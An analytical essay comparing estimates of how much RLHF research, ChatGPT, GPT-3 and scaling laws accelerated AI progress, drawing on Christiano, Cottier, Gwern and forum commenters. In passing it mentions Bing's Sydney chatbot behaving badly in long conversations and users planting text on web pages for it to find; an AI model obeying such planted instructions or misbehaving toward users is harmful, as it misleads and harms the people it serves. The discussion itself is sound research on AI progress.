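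OpenAI reportedly released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies (Willison, 2023, *19th February 2023*). If its fear was justified, ChatGPT brought the public's discovery forward only slightly. But OpenAI also believed a false rumour about Anthropic's plans, so its fear doesn't show that a rival was close.

The critic raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% when he read that it had 100 million monthly users in January. That figure came from Similarweb, which estimates traffic from browser extensions. Willison put more trust in a report, based on two people with knowledge of the numbers, that ChatGPT had 30 million users two months after launch. The two figures may not count users in the same way, but 30 million gave less reason for a large revision. Both figures are evidence that ChatGPT was popular, but they don't measure how much anyone invested because of it.

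### Could ChatGPT have worked without RLHF?

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two models that OpenAI sold through its API, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Both used a GPT-3.5 base model. According to commenters who had read OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI trained 002 by supervised learning on the model's answers that reviewers rated highest. It trained 003 with RLHF and released it a few days before ChatGPT.

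Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons in which the gain from 002 to 003 was real but modest. A commenter who had worked with these models most days for about a year found the big improvement came between the original GPT-3 and 002. Another commenter disagreed. He had run small Turing tests on 002 and found the results unimpressive, but on the day ChatGPT came out he quickly felt it was much better at dialogue. He admitted he might have been giving 002 poor instructions. Someone else thought ChatGPT was about as good as 003 and had a worse interface.

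These are impressions from a handful of users, and RLHF may not explain all of the difference they noticed. OpenAI warned that it might have trained different models on different data, and it could have used other new methods in 003. One commenter suspected that ChatGPT seemed better partly because it could use more of the conversation as context, which has nothing to do with RLHF. Still, comparing 002 with 003 gives much better evidence than comparing InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, which had no such training.

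The bigger difficulty is that 002 had learned from human ratings too, so comparing it with 003 shows roughly what reinforcement learning added once reviewers had already rated answers. Some commenters counted the training of 002 as a kind of reinforcement learning. The modest difference between the models supports Christiano if "no RLHF" means that OpenAI skips the last stage. But if it means that nobody has thought of training language models on human ratings, 002 wouldn't exist either. Christiano's claim was about supervised training on good dialogues, which needs no ratings, and neither model tests that directly.

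The critic's second comparison is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, behaved badly in some long conversations, and the writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic concluded that a few months of work with the next-best method had produced an "economically unviable" product, and that RLHF had made it possible to sell a chatbot.

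This is weak evidence. Gwern was guessing about the training. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted text for it to find, an attack that didn't work on ChatGPT, which couldn't search. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. It repeated itself a lot, unlike 002 and LaMDA, a Google model from early 2022, neither of which was trained with RLHF. The critic accepted that poor data might be to blame, but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with more supervised training alone, it would still fail far worse than ChatGPT.

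Sydney does show that the average quality of answers may be the wrong thing to compare. Gwern argued that a small gain on ordinary tests is weak evidence of how a product will hold up when hostile users attack it. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot mainly by its bad answers. This fits Brin's recollection that Google was too scared to release chatbots that "say dumb things". If companies held back for fear of bad answers, a method that made those answers rarer could bring a release forward by months, even if most users barely noticed the difference.

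But even a chatbot that embarrasses its owner shows the public what language models can do. If most of ChatGPT's effect came from surprise, a worse chatbot might have had much of the same effect on investors. The critic's argument from Sydney is stronger if the milestone is the first profitable chatbot than if it is the public noticing language models.

Commenters also mentioned Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and had impressed many people. The company seemed to train them on role-play dialogues, which would support Christiano's view, but nobody in the discussion knew whether it also used RLHF.

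### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano says he never thought that RLHF would fail to happen, and suggests that John Schulman would have done it. Schulman had turned to language models after GPT-3 and, as Patel confirms in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, led the creation of ChatGPT. But Schulman also cared about safety, and the critic thought he might have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

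Christiano imagined a world without his own work, in which Schulman goes ahead. The critic imagined one in which Christiano is still there and persuades others to stop. RLHF would be delayed longer in the critic's world, but that delay would be the effect of a campaign against the technique, not of the research.

The critic wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano. Such teams would be good evidence if they had started before ChatGPT, since any company could have copied it afterwards. Christiano's own history of the project gives the critic some support. He writes that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. If few people thought the idea would work, few rivals were likely to be trying it, and the rediscovery delay in 2017 could have been long.

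ChatGPT also changed researchers' minds. One wrote in an editorial for Last Week in AI that its most important lesson was how much carefully collected human feedback improves language models, and suspected that many colleagues had changed their views too. This suggests that the value of human feedback wasn't obvious to all researchers even by late 2022. But this isn't evidence against Christiano's substitute, because writing good dialogues and rating answers are both ways of collecting human feedback.

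In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (15 February 2023), the AI safety company Conjecture disputes the idea that someone else would have made the same advance anyway. It argues that markets find obvious improvements only when many informed people compete to find them. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a language model to write out its reasoning step by step. It says that a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and that laboratories then began training models to reason this way.

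Chain-of-thought prompting is a simple trick that anyone with access to a model could have found, so the example is a good reason to doubt that the field quickly picks up whatever is useful. But Conjecture gives no dates or sources for it. The example also can't show how long RLHF would have taken, because OpenAI was spending money on making its models useful, and no company was funding chain-of-thought prompting in that way.

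Conjecture added that small steps taken early can have large effects later, because progress is exponential for a time. The gap in capability does grow, but the lead in time stays the same. If capability grows 15-fold a year, the gap from an early 2% gain also grows 15-fold a year. By the formula for compute multipliers, though, the gain brings every later milestone, including general AI, forward by just under three days. This lasting lead still matters for Christiano's estimates, since he expected later catching-up to cancel most of the delay from avoiding RLHF.

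Conjecture also rejected Christiano's overhang argument, saying that finding what an existing model can do is the same as discovering a new capability, and that later models then build on it sooner. It objected too that every safety researcher could excuse a small speed-up by saying that others would have done the work anyway, and that the small speed-ups would add up. Christiano's expectation partly allows for this, since he thought that all such accidental contributions together are a small part of progress.

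When a commenter argued that Christiano's work had changed nothing if others would have done it anyway, he answered that in most of science, the main effect of any work is that something gets done sooner or in a different way. The dispute is about how much sooner RLHF was developed because of his work.

His position also allows the delay without him to be different for safety research and for commercial products. He says that his team worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and that others would have developed it when it mattered. Suppose that without him RLHF for language models had arrived in early 2022 instead of 2019. Safety researchers would have waited three years for it, but a chatbot based on a model that finished training in early 2022 might have come out only a few months late. He could then claim, without contradicting himself, that his work helped safety research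 a lot and sped up AI only a little.

But he concedes that starting early helped less than he had hoped. Most of the safety methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3 and began to work only later. He had expected some of them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. He says the most compelling argument against the value of his team's work is that the team could have waited.

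Even some of the harshest critics of RLHF accept that others would have invented it. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* objects to the technique's existence, but grants at the start that its inventors had little effect because someone else probably would have developed it.

### From ChatGPT to RLHF

The estimates of 1–4 and 8–16 weeks are both for ChatGPT. To get an estimate for RLHF, we have to multiply:

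effect of RLHF research = effect of ChatGPT × share that needed RLHF × share that nobody else would have supplied

The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF and didn't think anyone else was about to supply it. The middle of his range then gives 12 × 0.5 × 1 = 6 weeks. Christiano gave no shares. If we assume, for illustration, that RLHF accounted for 20% of ChatGPT's impact and that others weren't about to supply 50% of that, the middle of his range gives 2.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.25 weeks, or about two days.

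| | Critic's shares (50%, 100%) | Illustrative shares for Christiano (20%, 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT worth 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 days |
| ChatGPT worth 2.5 weeks | 9 days | 2 days |

On these numbers, about half of the disagreement is about ChatGPT and half is about substitutes for RLHF. If they settled only one, their estimates would still differ by a factor of about five.

A footnote that Christiano added long after the post gives a similar figure by another route. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, and that this put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top 10. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, in line with his "few days". He calls these wild guesses and says there is room for debate in both directions. Since the figure includes his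 work on training language models, RLHF's share would be smaller. He still thinks that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour compared with the other training methods that developers would have used.

He writes that those days are, in some sense, a big acceleration for one person to cause. But he thinks that bringing a moment like ChatGPT forward by a week did little harm, because few people were working to reduce the risks of AI in an average week of 2018.

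Both men thought a count of weeks might miss the most important effect. The critic worried more about how many organisations ChatGPT had brought into the field. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and that regulation would be harder to pass once both were racing. Another commenter thought regulation could become easier to pass, because large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors and a public alarmed by sudden advances might support it too. If that slowed AI down later, ChatGPT's total speed-up could be small or even negative. Christiano thought the strongest case against his team's work was that people who cared about safety had helped to train large language models at all, an objection that had little to do with RLHF.

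## Why do the estimates for scaling laws differ from those for RLHF?

Christiano estimates, in days, how much his RLHF work sped up the arrival of general AI, while Cottier estimates, in months, how much GPT-3 sped up the next language models of two companies. Cottier's figure is about 60 times as large if we count "a few days" as three, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more GPT-3 mattered, because the two estimates are about different events.

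### How Cottier reached six months

Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months (90% interval 1 to 18). He began with his estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months ahead of the trend, then lowered it for two reasons. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with models such as BERT, told him that she didn't think GPT-3 had surprised leading researchers, and called it "impressive from an engineering point of view". He also thought the trend didn't sufficiently reflect top developers' interest in language models since 2018. He made both adjustments by intuition, and widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about the two companies' plans.

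Turc answered him about two years after the event, when GPT-3 may have looked more predictable than it had been. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern recalls that readers first scoffed at the GPT-3 paper as an absurd waste of money, but that half a year later, after the API had impressed people and the paper had won a prize, researchers said they had seen it coming. If Turc's memory had shifted in the same way, the speed-up would be closer to 11 months.

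In his summary for Rethink Priorities, Cottier also gives six months as the time anyone else would have needed to discover GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it if OpenAI hadn't published the papers. He took this figure from his estimate for DeepMind and Google, so it isn't separate evidence. The figure covers GPT-3 and the scaling laws together, and nobody seems to have published an estimate for the paper by Kaplan and colleagues alone.

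The scaling-laws paper came out four months before the GPT-3 paper, which showed the loss still falling roughly as predicted in much larger models. Without the first paper, rivals could still have learned from the second that scaling improves models predictably. The scaling-laws paper therefore brought that lesson forward by at most about four months, assuming OpenAI would still have published GPT-3 when it did.

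The formula didn't convince every reader either. Gwern admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 essay on GPT-3, that he had expected the gains to tail off despite the scaling papers. He had thought it might be hard to justify models with more than about 100 billion parameters, until GPT-3 changed his mind.

The researchers behind the scaling laws have since called them very important. Anthropic has written that members of its founding team developed the laws in 2019 and then led the work on GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". That describes the effect of the research rather than the effect of publishing it.

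In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and their colleagues at Anthropic wrote that predictable gains, together with the useful abilities that appear in larger models, drive the rapid development of large generative models. But any developer that trains models of several sizes and plots the results can see that the gains are predictable, even if no one publishes a law, so this explanation doesn't show that publishing the scaling laws mattered.

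### Was belief in scaling the scarce input?

Gwern argued in 2020 that OpenAI's rivals had the money and computers for a model like GPT-3 and lacked only "the courage of their convictions". Training GPT-3 took about twice as much computation as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, so DeepMind could have afforded to train a large language model. Gwern also pointed to AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest. He thought companies could have built something like it years earlier, but nobody believed in the approach enough to try until the computing cost about $1,000.

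He turned this into a rule of thumb: somebody attempts a large training run once their resources multiplied by their fanaticism pass a threshold. As computing gets cheaper, people need less fanaticism. Cottier's estimates of the cost of the final training run, $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's replica 27 months later, imply that the price fell about 2.4-fold a year. Then

delay in years = ln(OpenAI's price / the price a rival would pay) / ln 2.4

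A rival willing to pay half of OpenAI's price would have waited about 10 months, and one willing to pay a tenth would have waited over two and a half years. Cottier's figure of six months corresponds to a rival willing to pay about 65% of OpenAI's price. These figures are rough because the price fell in steps as new chips came out, rather than smoothly.

One commenter thought that developers who scaled up one paper at a time would trail OpenAI by at most a handful of years. Gwern didn't dispute this estimate, but replied that a gap of that size determines who gets there first.

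People made opposite forecasts about how rivals would react to GPT-3. Gwern thought it was unlikely to change many organisations' research philosophies, much less start an arms race. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a forum post from the same summer, predicted that it would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google and Facebook within months.

Neither forecast held up well. DeepMind's Gopher used about twice as much computation as GPT-3, far short of 100 times. *Is the scaling race finally on?*, a post from spring 2022, observed that developers had repeatedly replicated GPT-3 but nobody had published results from a much larger model. Still, many organisations had changed course. In a May 2022 essay, Gwern noted that several had built their own GPT-3s and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling, though he still thought most researchers had no interest in it.

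The slow growth in model size is weaker evidence of disbelief in scaling than it seems. Eighty-six days after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern pointed out that nobody had announced a new model of the ordinary kind even as large as Turing-NLG. But Meta needed 78 days to build its GPT-3 replica and about four more months to publish it, so nobody prompted by the paper could be expected to announce a model by then. Developers may also have had good reasons not to add parameters. The 2022 post partly attributes the lack of giant models to Hoffmann's correction of Kaplan's rule in favour of data over size.

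Money could explain the pause too. Gwern later wrote that GPT-3 had reached the limit of what an ordinary industrial research budget could buy, and that much larger gains would take vastly larger budgets, though he still blamed disbelief for companies' reluctance to spend more. If he was right about the budgets, GPT-3 was a single jump that others could match once computing got cheaper, and it did little to raise the pace of progress.

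Others thought the result was close. Turc told Cottier that somebody else would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale, though she couldn't guess when. A commenter replied to Gwern that it is hard to be fanatical without results, and that by 2020 AI had so many successes that a lack of conviction could hardly hold it back. That makes AlexNet a poor precedent, because researchers before 2012 had far less to encourage them.

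Cottier and Gwern agree that the rivals had the means but lacked the insight. They disagree about how soon the rivals would have worked it out. Irving's testimony supports the shorter estimate, at least for DeepMind.

### Years for a whole community

The largest figures come from a 2023 forum discussion about the rationalist and effective altruism communities, which had long worried about the dangers of advanced AI. One participant argued that the communities' ideas played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so considerably sped up the arrival of general AI. Someone estimated the speed-up at about five years. Another had assumed people meant 10 to 40 years, while one person who replied put the chance of a speed-up of more than a decade at only about 3%.

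Nobody showed a calculation for the larger figures. The most detailed reasoning came from a commenter who supposed that these communities had started serious work on general AI ten years early. Without them, video games and other industries would still have driven improvements in chips. As computing got cheaper, more people would have tried large networks, until one of them convinced investors. Progress would then have been faster than in our history because better hardware was already available. The commenter expected general AI to arrive less than four years later in that world, so less than 40% of the ten-year lead would remain.

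Another participant thought computing would become cheap enough for someone to try today's methods within a decade, which would limit the speed-up to about ten years. A third listed researchers who would have worked on AI anyway, including Hassabis and Sutskever.

These estimates don't conflict with Cottier's or Christiano's, because they measure the effect of removing far more. A world without these communities might have no OpenAI, and therefore none of the four disputed publications. It would also have fewer people working to make AI safe. One participant said they would not trade everything the forum had achieved for five more years before general AI.

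### The estimates side by side

Cottier's estimate for the public release of trained parameters was much smaller. He looked at Meta's OPT-175B and at BLOOM, a similar model that a large research collective released in 2022. He guessed that their release would speed up performance gains on practical tasks by only half a month, with an interval from zero to two months, because researchers could already experiment through APIs and other open models were coming out. He expected no significant effect on the development of more advanced models.

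| What is removed | Milestone | Assumed substitute | Main route | Persistence | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of GPT-3 (Cottier) | DeepMind's and Google's large language models | Their own slower scaling | Proof and belief | Not needed | 6 months (1 to 18) |
| Parameters of OPT-175B and BLOOM (Cottier) | Performance on practical tasks | APIs and other open models | Method | Not needed | Half a month (0 to 2) |
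| OpenAI's belief in scaling (a reply to Gwern) | Very advanced AI | Rivals scaling one paper at a time | Belief | Not stated | A handful of years at most |
| Two communities concerned about AI (forum) | General AI | Cheaper chips and later investors | New laboratories | Under 40% in one account | Under 4 years, 5 years or more |
| ChatGPT (the critic) | General AI | No rival close to a similar product | Money and a race | Not stated | 8–16 weeks |
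| ChatGPT (Christiano) | General AI | Discovery around GPT-4 | Money | Not stated | 1–4 weeks |
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | Schulman's team | Method | Low, since others catch up | A few days |

Only the two rows on ChatGPT share both a milestone and the thing removed, so the difference between them is mostly about facts. By contrast, Cottier could accept the estimate of a few days for Christiano's work without changing his own estimate of six months.

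### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption behind Cottier's six-month estimate, except the fourth, which builds on the third. A change is marked "definition" if it alters the question being asked and "fact" if it alters only the answer.

| Change | Kind | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 months |
| Remove only the GPT-3 paper and keep the API | Definition | Up to 6 weeks |
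| Time the world's best model, not a rival's | Definition | None directly |
| Time the world's best model, and assume OpenAI never trained GPT-3 | Definition | About 20 months |
| Keep the trend estimate unadjusted | Fact | 11 months |
| Assume rivals would pay a third of OpenAI's price | Fact | 15 months |
| Time general AI, with 10% persistence | Both | 18 days |
| Time general AI, with 50% persistence | Both | 3 months |

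The six weeks in the second row is the time between the paper and the demonstrations by API users that made GPT-3 famous. This estimate assumes rivals would have learned as much from the demonstrations as from the paper. If they needed the paper's details, its effect was larger.

Publishing GPT-3 didn't directly speed up the world's best model, because OpenAI already had it. If OpenAI had never trained it, Cottier's estimate implies that DeepMind would have produced the first such model around June 2021, about 20 months after GPT-3 finished training. That assumes nobody else would have got there sooner. So the estimated direct speedup is either zero or about 20 months, depending on whether we imagine that the publication or the research never happened.

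In the last two rows, the GPT-3 estimates fall within the ranges given for RLHF. At 10% persistence, a six-month speedup for a rival's model becomes a speedup of under three weeks for general AI, which is within Christiano's 1–4 weeks for ChatGPT. At 50% it becomes 13 weeks, within the critic's 8–16. Cottier's interval is wide, though. At 10% persistence, his 1 to 18 months becomes anything from three days to nearly eight weeks.

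We can also use a nearer milestone for ChatGPT. In May 2022, Gwern predicted that for the next two years the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, and said that ChatGPT had panicked the companies into dropping their caution. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. If the prediction would have held without ChatGPT, Bard would have opened at least 14 months later.

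Measured by this milestone, ChatGPT's effect is more than twice the six months Cottier estimated for GPT-3. The figure relies on one person's forecast, but he made it before the event, so hindsight can't have influenced it. To estimate the effect of RLHF research, we can multiply ChatGPT's effect by the shares used earlier for RLHF's part in ChatGPT and for the lack of substitutes. The critic's shares give seven months, and the illustrative shares for Christiano give about six weeks. Both are within Cottier's interval for GPT-3, so the large gap between the estimates for scaling and for RLHF disappears when both concern a rival's next product.

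The estimate for ChatGPT also depends on what would have alerted the public instead. Gwern suggests GPT-4, or perhaps the personality of Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The calculation that gave 2–6 days for the four months between ChatGPT and GPT-4 gives 9–23 days for the 15 months between ChatGPT and Claude 3.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Switching from a rival's model to general AI changes the definition of the speedup, but its effect on the estimate depends empirically on how much of the speedup persists. Cottier's six months is about 60 times three days. If 10% persists, the switch explains a factor of ten, or a little over half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. If 50% persists, it explains only a factor of two, or about a sixth of the gap. The rest has to come from other differences, such as Christiano's belief that somebody else would have developed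 RLHF.

Nobody has measured how long the speedup lasted for either scaling laws or RLHF. The commenter who discussed a ten-year head start thought that better hardware would let late starters catch up. Christiano's overhang argument is similar, but concerns developers who avoid RLHF. But in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic expected early investment to attract more, which would make a lead last longer.

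The speedups from GPT-3 and ChatGPT probably don't persist equally. If GPT-3 mainly changed beliefs, its lead shrinks when rivals reach the same conclusion from their own models, though they would still have lost whatever they could have built in the meantime. If ChatGPT attracted investors who would otherwise have stayed away, the chips and staff they paid for remain useful. Anyone who assigns 50% persistence to one publication and 10% to the other should explain why. Otherwise, a critic of RLHF could make GPT-3 look harmless, or a defender of RLHF could make GPT-3 look far worse, without any evidence.

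The two estimates also require different evidence about substitutes. For GPT-3, we need to know how much Google or DeepMind would have spent on a large language model in 2020, which we could learn from their budgets. For RLHF, we need to know whether Schulman's team or someone else would have found a method that worked about as well, which we couldn't learn from any budget from before ChatGPT.

People also disagree about how much publicity changed spending. After GPT-3, companies built similar models of about the same size. After ChatGPT, according to Gwern, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain with DeepMind and told the new group to build a competitor. Meta had already copied GPT-3, but one commenter claimed that its researchers weren't convinced that scaled-up versions of existing methods could surpass human intelligence until they saw ChatGPT. If that is right,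 copying a model is weak evidence of belief in scaling, and ChatGPT caused some of the change of mind that people attribute to the scaling laws or GPT-3.

Some of the effort that followed ChatGPT came from other AI research. In a note he added in 2025, Gwern says that Google's change of plan ended work on Gato, a DeepMind system that used one network to chat, play games and control a robot arm, and that similar approaches had only recently begun to reappear. The people who moved from Gato to the new chatbot were not extra investment, so counting them as part of the critic's $10 billion would overstate how much ChatGPT added. ChatGPT might even have delayed a milestone such as a general-purpose robot.
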